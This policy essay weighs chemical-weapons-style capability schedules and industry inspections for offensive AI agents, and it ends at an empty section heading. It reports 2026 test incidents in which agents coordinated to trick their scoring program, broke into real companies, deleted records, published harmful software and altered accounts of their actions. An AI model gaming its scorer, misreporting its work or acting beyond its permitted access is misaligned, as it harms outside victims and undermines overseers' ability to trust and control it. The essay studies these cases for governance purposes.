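# Governing Offensive AI Agents with Capability Schedules and Industry Inspections

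## The chemical weapons treaty and offensive AI agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and backs the ban with inspections of the civilian chemical industry. Almost every country belongs to it. Some ingredients of poison gas also go into pesticides, inks and plastics, so banning them outright would have closed legitimate factories. The Convention therefore ranks such chemicals on lists and requires governments to report who makes and handles them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, has the right to send inspectors into private plants.

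Computer security now has a similar problem. An offensive AI agent is an AI model joined to tools that let it find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, over many steps and with little human help. Security teams want the same ability so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. No treaty lists such agents, requires anyone to report them, or subjects the companies that build them to inspection. Whether governments could adapt the chemical weapons treaty's system to these agents is an open question that had little practical importance until recently.

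That changed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed break-ins by their own models. Greminger (2026) had named cybersecurity among the most acute dangers days before the July attack, in a speech to launch a report on a global compact on extreme AI risks. In September Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former Director-General of the OPCW, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Üzümcü's name also appears in a press release of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI. In November two legal scholars, Martin and Kelly (2026),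 went further in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that limits on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

Arms control specialists are less sure. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that arms treaties have traditionally covered capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, and that AI fits this tradition poorly. They reason that its main effects may come through the systems it changes rather than through objects that anyone can count. Much of the disagreement over an AI version of the Convention is about whether there is anything to count. If there is, a chemical-style regime could be built around it. For now, governments have blunter tools. In June, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to be offline worldwide for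 18 days. In response, Rasser (2026) called for an intermediate option in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

### What the Convention bans and how it checks

A country bound by the Convention, called a State Party, promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them. The original deadline was ten years after the treaty took effect, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The ban covers any toxic chemical held without a permitted purpose, whether or not it appears on a list.

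Negotiators drew up the treaty's lists, called schedules, to direct the checking and never meant them to mark the limits of the ban, Walker (2022) explains in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*. Walker worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office for 35 years. The strictest duties apply to the first of the three schedules, which covers chemicals with high value as weapons and little or no industrial use. The lightest apply to the third, which covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

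The treaty's other requirements build on these lists. Each government sets up a national authority, passes laws that bind its own companies and citizens, and declares its relevant sites and its production, imports and exports of listed chemicals. OPCW inspectors then visit declared sites to check the declarations. These inspections are routine and don't imply an accusation. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place on the other's territory, declared or not.

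When a member breaks the rules, the OPCW can set a deadline for it to comply, suspend its rights within the organisation, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer a serious case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. It has no force of its own, so the severity of any penalty depends on what other governments are willing to do. Membership also brings benefits, including emergency help against a chemical attack and freer trade in chemicals and know-how.

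The OPCW, which runs the treaty, is small. It fields about 100 international civil servants to enforce the Convention, according to a June 2026 Uppsala University essay on how inspectors might approach AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a study that looks to earlier treaties for lessons on AI, explains that the OPCW's members meet in a Conference of the States Parties, which elects an Executive Council of 41. The OPCW has also begun to study AI's uses in chemistry. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* describes the organisation's March 2026 report on AI tools that speed up the search for chemical pathways and could make it easier to design toxic substances.

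The treaty took about two decades to negotiate. Talks began after governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and produced an agreed text in September 1992. Governments signed the treaty in Paris in January 1993. A preparatory commission then spent four years settling issues the negotiators had left open and setting up the OPCW, and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. Walker credits the end of the Cold War with part of the success. The treaty now has 193 parties, and four states remain outside it.

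The treaty has worked well for the chemical weapons that members declared and much worse for those they hid. The United States finished destroying the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023. But Syria used chemical weapons on its own citizens while it was a member. Its most visible penalty came in 2021, when the other members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. In December 2024, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in Syria. Russia, also a member, used novichok nerve agents in attempts to kill a former spy and a leading opponent of its government.

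A second treaty of this kind would also go against the trend. The Convention was part of a burst of treaty-making. According to a count published by Uppsala University (2026), governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from the draft text and still failed to agree. Even the chemical regime is under strain. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warned that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

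### What an offensive AI agent consists of

The core of an agent is a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly during training until the model does well at its tasks, and the largest systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so an inspector cannot read through the weights and find the part that does the hacking. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

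Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser and a way to install software, and run in a loop. The model proposes an action, the tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text so that it can propose the next action. In the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, this loop ran for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch. This differs from earlier misuse of AI only in degree, but the difference is large. Attackers had previously used AI to write code or phishing emails or to automate single tasks, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes, whereas in July an agent system carried out the whole intrusion.

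The loop needs computing power, or compute. Training a model takes a great deal of it. Specialists measure this in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Running the trained model takes far less, but each additional agent and hour requires more, so an operator's compute limits how many agents can work at once and for how long.

An operator then gives the agent instructions about what to attack or defend. A developer may add safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests or by using separate filters to block them. The operator can change the instructions in seconds, and someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.

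Diplomats have discussed military AI for years, but mostly not AI agents. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that governments have historically approached military AI through autonomous weapons, and that wider military uses have received more attention since 2023. The UN's disarmament research institute published a study specifically about agents only this November (Lopez Conte 2026, in *Agentic AI and International Security*).

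The same AI agent can help either side in a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-based monitoring first detected the intruder in the July attack. To find out what had happened, its staff gave leading commercial models records of the attack, which included real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

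A rule against models that can handle attack code would have hurt the victim here. Chemical regulators face a similar problem, but theirs is somewhat easier because a nerve agent has few peaceful uses and a plant that makes tonnes of it is hard to explain. With an AI agent, the weights and tools may be identical in legitimate and harmful uses, and only the instructions and the owner's permission differ. Shaw and colleagues draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder to agree on when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. Shaw and colleagues think both conditions apply strongly to AI.

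### The break-ins of 2026

On 8 July OpenAI began a run of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents. These were capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and the company had switched off some safeguards to show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. An error in the test made some of their tasks impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents came to share an improvised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and organised large joint projects to trick the program that scored them. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information on how the scoring worked.

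Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They accessed credentials and a limited amount of internal data and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

The order in which people learned of this matters to the case for inspection. Hugging Face, the victim, made the first announcement on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and went public on 21 July. In late June, a monitoring alert had already led OpenAI staff to the same kind of behaviour in an earlier run of the test, but they decided that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now concedes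 that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The full scale of the incident became public on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a 37-page account that day, and that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, released 91 pages. Until then, the incident had publicly appeared to involve one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's account did not say how many agents were involved, but the company confirmed that METR's number was right.

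Outside investigators added something that the company's report had left out, but they worked on the company's terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, at its invitation. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR could say whether anything important was missing. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions but admits that some of its judgement calls were affected by concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An OPCW inspector at a declared plant has less reason to worry about future invitations, because the treaty obliges the host to admit inspectors.

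Anthropic's cases were smaller. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. In all four, a model in a hacking exercise had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside testing firm's set-up error had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

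The company first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded instead that the models had discounted good evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide.

The fourth case was a break-in from January 2026. Anthropic's first search missed the records, and staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This search was thorough and voluntary, but the break-in had gone unreported for about seven months, and only Anthropic could have found it. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases are in the records of companies that have not looked.

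Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

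These incidents show that current agents can break into working companies, which is the capability a treaty would address. They provide little evidence of how often criminals or armed forces use such agents, because each incident began in a test with safeguards reduced or absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain that the protections on their released products would have caught most or all of what happened. They may well be right, but those protections do not cover models that are never released. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a regime that began only when a product went on sale would have missed it.

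### Chemicals run out, weights do not

Chemical inspection works because a tonne of a chemical is in one place at a time and is used up when someone uses it. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year, turns 92 into pesticide and has 8 left in its tanks. An inspector can compare each figure with invoices, shipments and the level in the tank. If 5 tonnes have gone elsewhere, the figures won't add up and somebody must explain the gap. Chemicals also leave residues in soil, on equipment and in the bodies of victims. The OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories to analyse samples of these residues, and Walker writes that the laboratories have repeatedly proved their worth in cases of chemical weapons use.

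Weights can't be tallied this way, because copying them leaves the original complete, and the developer's holdings look the same before and after a theft. Every copy works exactly as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Destroying nerve agent reduces the world's supply, whereas deleting a set of weights removes one copy out of an unknown number. Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models exist, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists the ease of downloading, copying and modifying advanced models among the reasons why controls built for nuclear material suit AI badly.

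An agent does consume compute, which requires physical hardware. An August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks points out that a training cluster consists of thousands of advanced chips, which puts it somewhere between a weapon that inspectors can recognise and a technology, like biotechnology, that blends into ordinary industry. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think verification is hard for any military capability that depends on software, but they include limits on computing hardware among the methods that might work. Inspectors can visit hardware and count it. However, hardware is a better guide to who can train a powerful model than to who can run one. Hugging Face, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines in the same week that it discovered the attack.

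Agents leave traces in logs, such as the 17,000 events at Hugging Face and the 481 million records at Anthropic. But logs exist only if someone, usually the company under inspection, chooses to keep them, and they can be falsified. METR found that in roughly 7 percent of the agent records it evaluated, the agents had slightly altered the account of what they did. If someone copies the weights to a machine that keeps no logs, inspectors may have nothing to sample.

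## Earlier plans to copy the treaty for cyber weapons

Computer security specialists faced the same difficulty long before AI agents existed. Malicious software, like model weights, is easy to copy, and stealing it leaves the original in place. In the early 2010s, some of these specialists nevertheless asked whether the Convention could be a template for a treaty on cyber weapons, meaning programs that states use to spy on, disrupt or damage other countries' computers. Governments never negotiated such a treaty. The objections that defeated the idea concerned code, though, and several apply differently to a trained model.

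### Geers's cyber weapons convention

Kenneth Geers, an American naval investigator posted to NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, proposed the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model in *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010) and developed the idea in *Strategic Cyber Security* (2011). He credited the treaty's success to five features: political will, universal membership, assistance to members, prohibition and inspection. He thought the first three would carry over to computers, but prohibition and inspection would not.

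Fear of cyberattacks by states and terrorists might be enough to bring the United States, Russia, China and the European Union together. Universal membership would help because attackers route their traffic through countries that don't cooperate with the victim's police. An international body could train members' experts and send a crisis team to a country under attack. Geers also wanted members to share live data on internet traffic, since many attacks happen too fast for a visiting inspector.

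A ban was difficult because cyber weapons are hard to define. In May 2009 alone, the security company Kaspersky found 42,520 different malicious or unwanted programs on its customers' computers. An intruder with a stolen password may not need any of them, because the tools that administrators use every day can be enough. Inspection was impractical because there were too many computers to check. The OPCW could visit any of about 5,000 industrial sites, which Geers considered a large but manageable number. The United States alone had 383 million computers connected directly to the internet, and a programmer could use any of them to write an attack. Geers suggested that a treaty might have to drop "weapons" from its title and become an Internet Security Convention.

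The features Geers kept help explain why countries join the chemical treaty, but he dropped most of what the treaty does after they have joined. His version would have been closer to a mutual aid pact. Geers himself did not rate arms control highly. When he scored four ways of protecting a country against cyberattack, arms control scored lower than an upgrade to the internet's addressing system.

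### Weapons that work too well to give up

In *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* (2014), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Brown and Friedman doubted Geers's assumption that a treaty fails if nobody can check compliance. They pointed out that states signed the Biological Weapons Convention although it has almost no means of verification. They thought it mattered more whether governments considered the weapon worth having.

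Brown and Friedman's evidence is a count of the states that possessed chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 2000. Possession fell most steeply just after the two treaties opened for signature, so the treaties probably had some effect. But some countries gave up chemical weapons after the biological treaty opened, before they were obliged to. Gas is expensive to store safely, depends on the wind, can drift back over the army that released it, and is a poor deterrent against a nuclear power. Cyber weapons, by contrast, already worked well in 2014 and were improving quickly, which Brown and Friedman considered perhaps the greatest single obstacle to a treaty. They added that gas attacks produce gruesome pictures that turn the public against the weapon, while disabling a network usually produces none.

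The count doesn't show how much the treaties themselves achieved, and Brown and Friedman admit that nobody has reliably estimated how many states would have disarmed without them. Their argument is still a serious one, and it is stronger for AI agents than it was for malware. An exploit, code that takes advantage of a particular weakness, has few uses besides getting into a system. Few governments would give up the model inside an agent, because it can also write software, find weaknesses for system owners to repair, and sort through the records of an attack, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

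But the argument is much stronger against a ban than against inspection. The Convention let the chemical industry keep its dual-use chemicals in return for reports and visits. A regime that let companies keep capable models on similar terms would demand much less of them than disarmament. It would demand more of armed forces than of companies, because armed forces would have to reveal or give up something they value, so Brown and Friedman's objection still applies to them.

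Brown and Friedman also considered, as a motive for restraint, that states should be more willing to renounce a weapon that might harm their own side. They thought this motive weak for cyber weapons, because an attacker whose program escapes can tell its own defenders which hole to close. The motive now looks more important, because closing one hole helps less against an agent that can look for another. In the break-ins of 2026, agents attacked companies that no operator had chosen as targets. This gives governments a reason for caution that ordinary malware did not, but that reason may not last. Brown and Friedman note that scientists took decades to conclude that biological weapons would remain dangerous to their users. Developers of AI agents may well expect to solve their control problem sooner.

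### Somewhere for inspectors to go

Brown and Friedman argue that nuclear arms control has done fairly well largely because building a bomb takes warehouse-sized buildings, radioactive material and thousands of specialists. An offensive cyber centre has none of these, and nothing it imported would look suspicious. Inspectors would first have to find it among thousands of software firms, many of which would resist visits for fear of industrial espionage. Even if they arrived at short notice, they would find something very like an ordinary programming company, and they could not tell it from a centre for cyber defence.

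The same article provides a test for other technologies. If a weapon is expensive to develop, fewer states and groups can have it, so inspectors have fewer places to watch and a cheat is more likely to face retaliation. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, meets this test far better than writing malware, because it takes thousands of advanced chips that few companies can afford. This training probably happens at far fewer sites than the 5,000 chemical plants that Geers found manageable.

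Running a finished model is another matter, and some rough arithmetic shows how different it is. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for every token it reads or writes. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

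- Training needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips will be busy for about five weeks.
- A long break-in during which the agent reads and writes 10 million tokens needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a six-millionth as much. Even if the chips work at a tenth of their training efficiency, one server with eight of them could supply this in an afternoon.

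The numbers are illustrative, and the largest models need more of everything. The gap between the two figures matters most for inspection, because ten thousand chips need a large building with its own cooling and power supply, while one server fits in a cupboard. Hiding becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A campaign with tens of thousands of them, the number OpenAI was testing in July, would need a data centre. A spy agency trying to get into one ministry would need far fewer.

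In *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, Roguski (2021), a lecturer in international law, had already found that ordinary code is hard to inspect. Cyber weapons are easy to copy, store and move, so inspectors would need access to a government's entire network rather than particular sites. Roguski thought no state would agree to this. Finished models would be even harder to inspect, because a government could run its copy on rented machines in another country.

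The objection that there is nowhere to inspect is therefore much weaker for training, but stronger for everything afterwards. Even for training, a walk through the building would reveal little without technical checks, because chips training a model that can break into computers look just like chips training a translation system. A state that starts from an open-weight model can also skip the expensive stage of training, so inspecting large training runs would mostly control abilities that no published model has yet.

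### Inspection ruins an exploit but leaves a model intact

Roguski's other objection was more damaging, because it would apply even if a government gave inspectors full access. He divides a cyber weapon into three parts: a propagation method that carries the code to the target, an exploit that uses a weakness there to get in, and a payload that does the spying or damage. Attackers fit the parts to the target. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, crossed into the plant's isolated network on an employee's memory stick. In the SolarWinds attack, disclosed in 2020, the intruders hid their code in the official updates of a widely used network management program.

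Inspectors under the Convention can verify a stock of chemicals without destroying it, but inspecting an exploit would make it useless. An exploit works only while the weakness it targets remains unpatched, and an inspector has to read its code to verify it. Other states that learn what is in the code can repair their systems and update the software that detects intruders.

Governments closely guard their knowledge of software flaws. Even states with policies for reporting these flaws to manufacturers disclose only about 90 percent of those they find, according to Roguski, who presumes they keep the rest for national security. One White House official called demands for immediate disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". Export controls on intrusion software already exist, but Roguski doubts that states would accept similar limits on tools their own police and spies depend on.

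This objection weakens more than any other when the weapon is an AI agent. Testers can put the agent in a practice network with planted weaknesses and record how far it gets. This shows them how capable it is without revealing a secret way into anyone's computers. Repairing the planted weaknesses does not make the agent any less able to find different ones elsewhere. In this respect the agent resembles a chemical, because analysing a sample leaves the rest of the stock as potent as before.

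Part of the problem Roguski described remains, because a military agent would probably come with private exploits and purpose-built tools that inspection would spoil. Inspectors could agree to test the model without them, but the result might then understate what the whole system can do. If they tested the agent on widely used commercial software instead of a practice network, it might discover real weaknesses, and others would then have a reason to steal the record of the test.

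Inspecting AI models also carries a danger that Roguski did not have to consider, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets its entire ability for as long as they like. The earlier secrecy objection was that inspection would destroy a cyber weapon, since someone who reads an exploit can defend against it, and perhaps reuse it for a while. With AI models, the fear is that inspection will spread the weapon, and a company or government could reasonably refuse to let inspectors near the weights for this reason. The tests don't require inspectors to hold a copy, since the owner can run the model on its own machines while they watch, but they then have to trust that the owner is running the right model.

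### Rules on use instead of possession

Some scholars disagreed with the critics. In a 2018 article calling for an international cyberwar convention, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argued that none of the obstacles was insurmountable. She pointed out that chemicals also have civilian uses, and that the treaty's negotiators had dealt with this through detailed rules, national reporting, intrusive monitoring and penalties. She believed these measures had so far deterred major violations, but that overstates their success, because Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member.

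Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's better argument is that a cyber treaty may only need to establish who was responsible after an attack. Nuclear treaties limit weapons because a single launch does irreparable harm. Most cyberattacks do less damage, and the victim can usually still retaliate afterwards. She would therefore forbid certain acts, such as using a cyber weapon first or attacking civilian targets, but allow countries to possess the weapons. A joint body would trace attacks for all members. She modeled this body on the monitoring network of the nuclear test ban treaty, which has a planned 337 facilities and makes its findings available to countries that could not collect or interpret the data themselves. The joint body's conclusions would also be more believable than an accusation by one government.

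This reply defends the idea of a treaty by giving up the chemical model's inspections. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concedes that monitoring who possesses cyber weapons would be close to impossible, and that limits on developing them would be impractical because nobody can reliably define a cyber weapon before it is used. Her treaty would have no schedules of weapons and no routine visits to software firms. It would mainly borrow the help that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members, such as emergency aid after an attack.

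Expert opinion then moved largely in her direction. Dahinden, a former Swiss ambassador to Washington, thought that existing arms control could not simply be transferred to cyberspace but offered promising leads. His *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?* (2022) called for innovative approaches backed by political pressure. *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) draws on a literature review and expert interviews. The obstacles it analyses include dual use, the spread of the tools, constant technical progress, the importance of private companies, and the difficulty of defining weapons, verifying limits and tracing attacks. ESMT Berlin's press release on this work, *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), adds a lack of political will to these obstacles and favours the remedy named in its title.

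The Stimson Center's 2024 review *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* likewise favours regulating behaviour and its results over regulating technologies, and recommends several narrow agreements instead of one broad treaty. It notes that most supporters of cyber arms control are quick to add that existing treaties cannot be transferred wholesale. This consensus rests on informed judgement rather than on any failed attempt to inspect cyber weapons.

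Rules on use fit AI agents less well than they fit malware, because a ban on striking first assumes that somebody decides to strike. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. The company had built very capable agents, reduced their safeguards and contained them badly, all on its own premises before the attack. Under a treaty that covered only attacks, inspectors would have had nothing to check until the damage was done. The case for examining possession and testing, an approach cyber specialists had mostly given up on, is therefore stronger for agents.

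Tracing an attack may also become harder. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, and OpenAI made the connection only because it had noticed suspicious activity on its own network. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on a private server, no developer would have seen any suspicious activity. Even if investigators had confidently identified the model, they would not have known who used it, since anyone could have downloaded it. A joint body like the one Eilstrup-Sangiovanni proposed could ask AI companies to search their logs after an attack, but that would help only with models that run on the companies' own systems.

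The objection that technology changes faster than treaties is also stronger for AI agents. Pleil, one of the researchers behind the interview study, discusses it in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*. The article warns that the technology will have advanced by the time officials even discuss a regulation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni answered that all arms control faces this problem and that treaties provide for regular reviews. She noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists and verification rules have needed updating. But that treaty took two decades to negotiate, and AI agents went from assisting human attackers to carrying out whole intrusions in a small fraction of that time.

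Geers thought malicious code was too hard to define for a treaty to ban it. A treaty could define AI agents by what they do, which testers can measure, instead of by their code. For example, a rule that applied to any model able to break into a certain kind of practice network would not need rewriting whenever a company released a new model. It would still apply to defenders' models as well as attackers', and that part of the definition problem is no easier than it was in 2010.

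## What a schedule of cyber capabilities would list

A treaty that defined AI agents by what they can do would still have to settle how much ability is too much and what an agent's owner must do at each level. The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators settled these questions for chemicals with three lists and a set of thresholds in kilograms and tonnes.

### How the chemical lists work

Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical's schedule depends on how useful it would be as a weapon and how much civilian industry needs it. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene is on Schedule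 3 because manufacturers need large amounts of it to make plastics, even though it killed soldiers in the First World War. The guidelines only list factors for negotiators to consider, so no level of toxicity automatically puts a chemical on a schedule.

Many entries cover a whole family of chemicals by giving a chemical skeleton and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it. Every combination counts, so a chemist can't get a nerve agent off the list by swapping one listed group for another. The schedules have only 47 numbered entries, but the OPCW's handbook covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members have declared, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC).

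A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For everything else, the duties of a plant depend on how much it handles in a year:

| Chemical | Plant must declare above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, a drug that incapacitates | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
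| Schedule 2: ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, as NACWC's *Thresholds* notes, so many plants report to the OPCW without ever receiving a routine visit. A plant must declare under Schedule 2 if the amount it produced, processed or consumed exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, or if it expects to exceed the threshold in the next year, according to the treaty rules reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. For the other rows in the table, only production counts.

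The last two rows cover factories that make chemicals on none of the lists but could switch to making dangerous ones. Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine occur in nerve agents and mustard gas, and a plant that makes pesticides from them may also have the equipment and staff to make weapons. *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, states that inspections of such plants aim to check that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

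### Thiodiglycol in ink and in mustard gas

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink, textile-printing dyes, rubber and varnish, according to the hazardous-substance database Haz-Map. It is also used to make mustard gas. During the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, an Iranian diplomat arranged for a West German firm to buy 210 tons of it from an American supplier. Iran Watch's *Iran Chemical Milestones* says that 90 tons reportedly reached Iran before US customs agents intercepted the other 120. Time reported that Alcolac International, a Baltimore company, agreed to plead guilty to breaking export laws after customs agents accused it of illegally shipping hundreds of tons, and that prosecutors believed the chemical had ended up in both Iran and Iraq.

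Middlemen were essential to this trade in chemical weapons precursors. Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, reconstructed the dealings of two middlemen, partly from the Dutch trial of Frans van Anraat, who had procured ingredients for Iraq's mustard gas and nerve agents. Tucker concluded that smugglers' methods had not changed fundamentally in two decades.

The Convention lists thiodiglycol among the ingredients on Schedule 2. A pen factory that uses 800 kilograms a year does not have to declare it. A dye works that uses 6 tonnes must declare it but is not routinely inspected. A chemical plant that makes 40 tonnes must declare it and accept routine inspections.

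Many factories buy their chemicals already diluted, so the treaty also needs a rule for mixtures. In principle, it exempts weak mixtures unless someone could easily recover enough of the chemical to pose a risk. Members set a numerical limit in the OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000), which exempts mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2 ingredient or a Schedule 3 chemical. A factory that uses 100 tonnes of a 25 percent thiodiglycol solution handles 25 tonnes of the chemical, well above the inspection threshold, but need not declare any of it.

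Agreeing on a concentration limit for the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 took much longer. In 2000 the members asked the OPCW's scientific advisers to study the question so that they could decide the following year, but they didn't decide until December 2009. The OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) exempts mixtures containing up to 1 percent of such a chemical, or up to 10 percent if the plant's yearly amount is below the inspection threshold. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking members, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), whether they had put these limits into their laws. A mixture rule for AI models is likely to be harder to agree on, because nobody can measure the share of one model in another as precisely as a laboratory can measure a chemical's concentration, which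 is to a fraction of a percent.

### A ban on purposes

What is illegal depends on the purpose test, formally called the general purpose criterion, not on any of these quantities. Under Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical or ingredient is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity.

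One kilogram of thiodiglycol is therefore a chemical weapon if someone intends to turn it into mustard gas, even though the threshold for declaring it is one tonne. Holding a thousand tonnes is legal if the chemical is for making ink. Inspectors cannot see intentions, but they can compare a stock with the amount the business needs. If the pen factory that uses 800 kilograms a year had 50 tonnes in its yard, its owner would have to explain why.

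The treaty states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". If they did, anyone who invented a new poison could keep it legally until members amended the lists. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules because it has so many civilian uses, but it is a chemical weapon when someone uses it to choke people. Because the ban doesn't depend on the lists, negotiators could keep them short and use them to send inspectors to the sites most worth visiting.

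### Agents that attack without being told to

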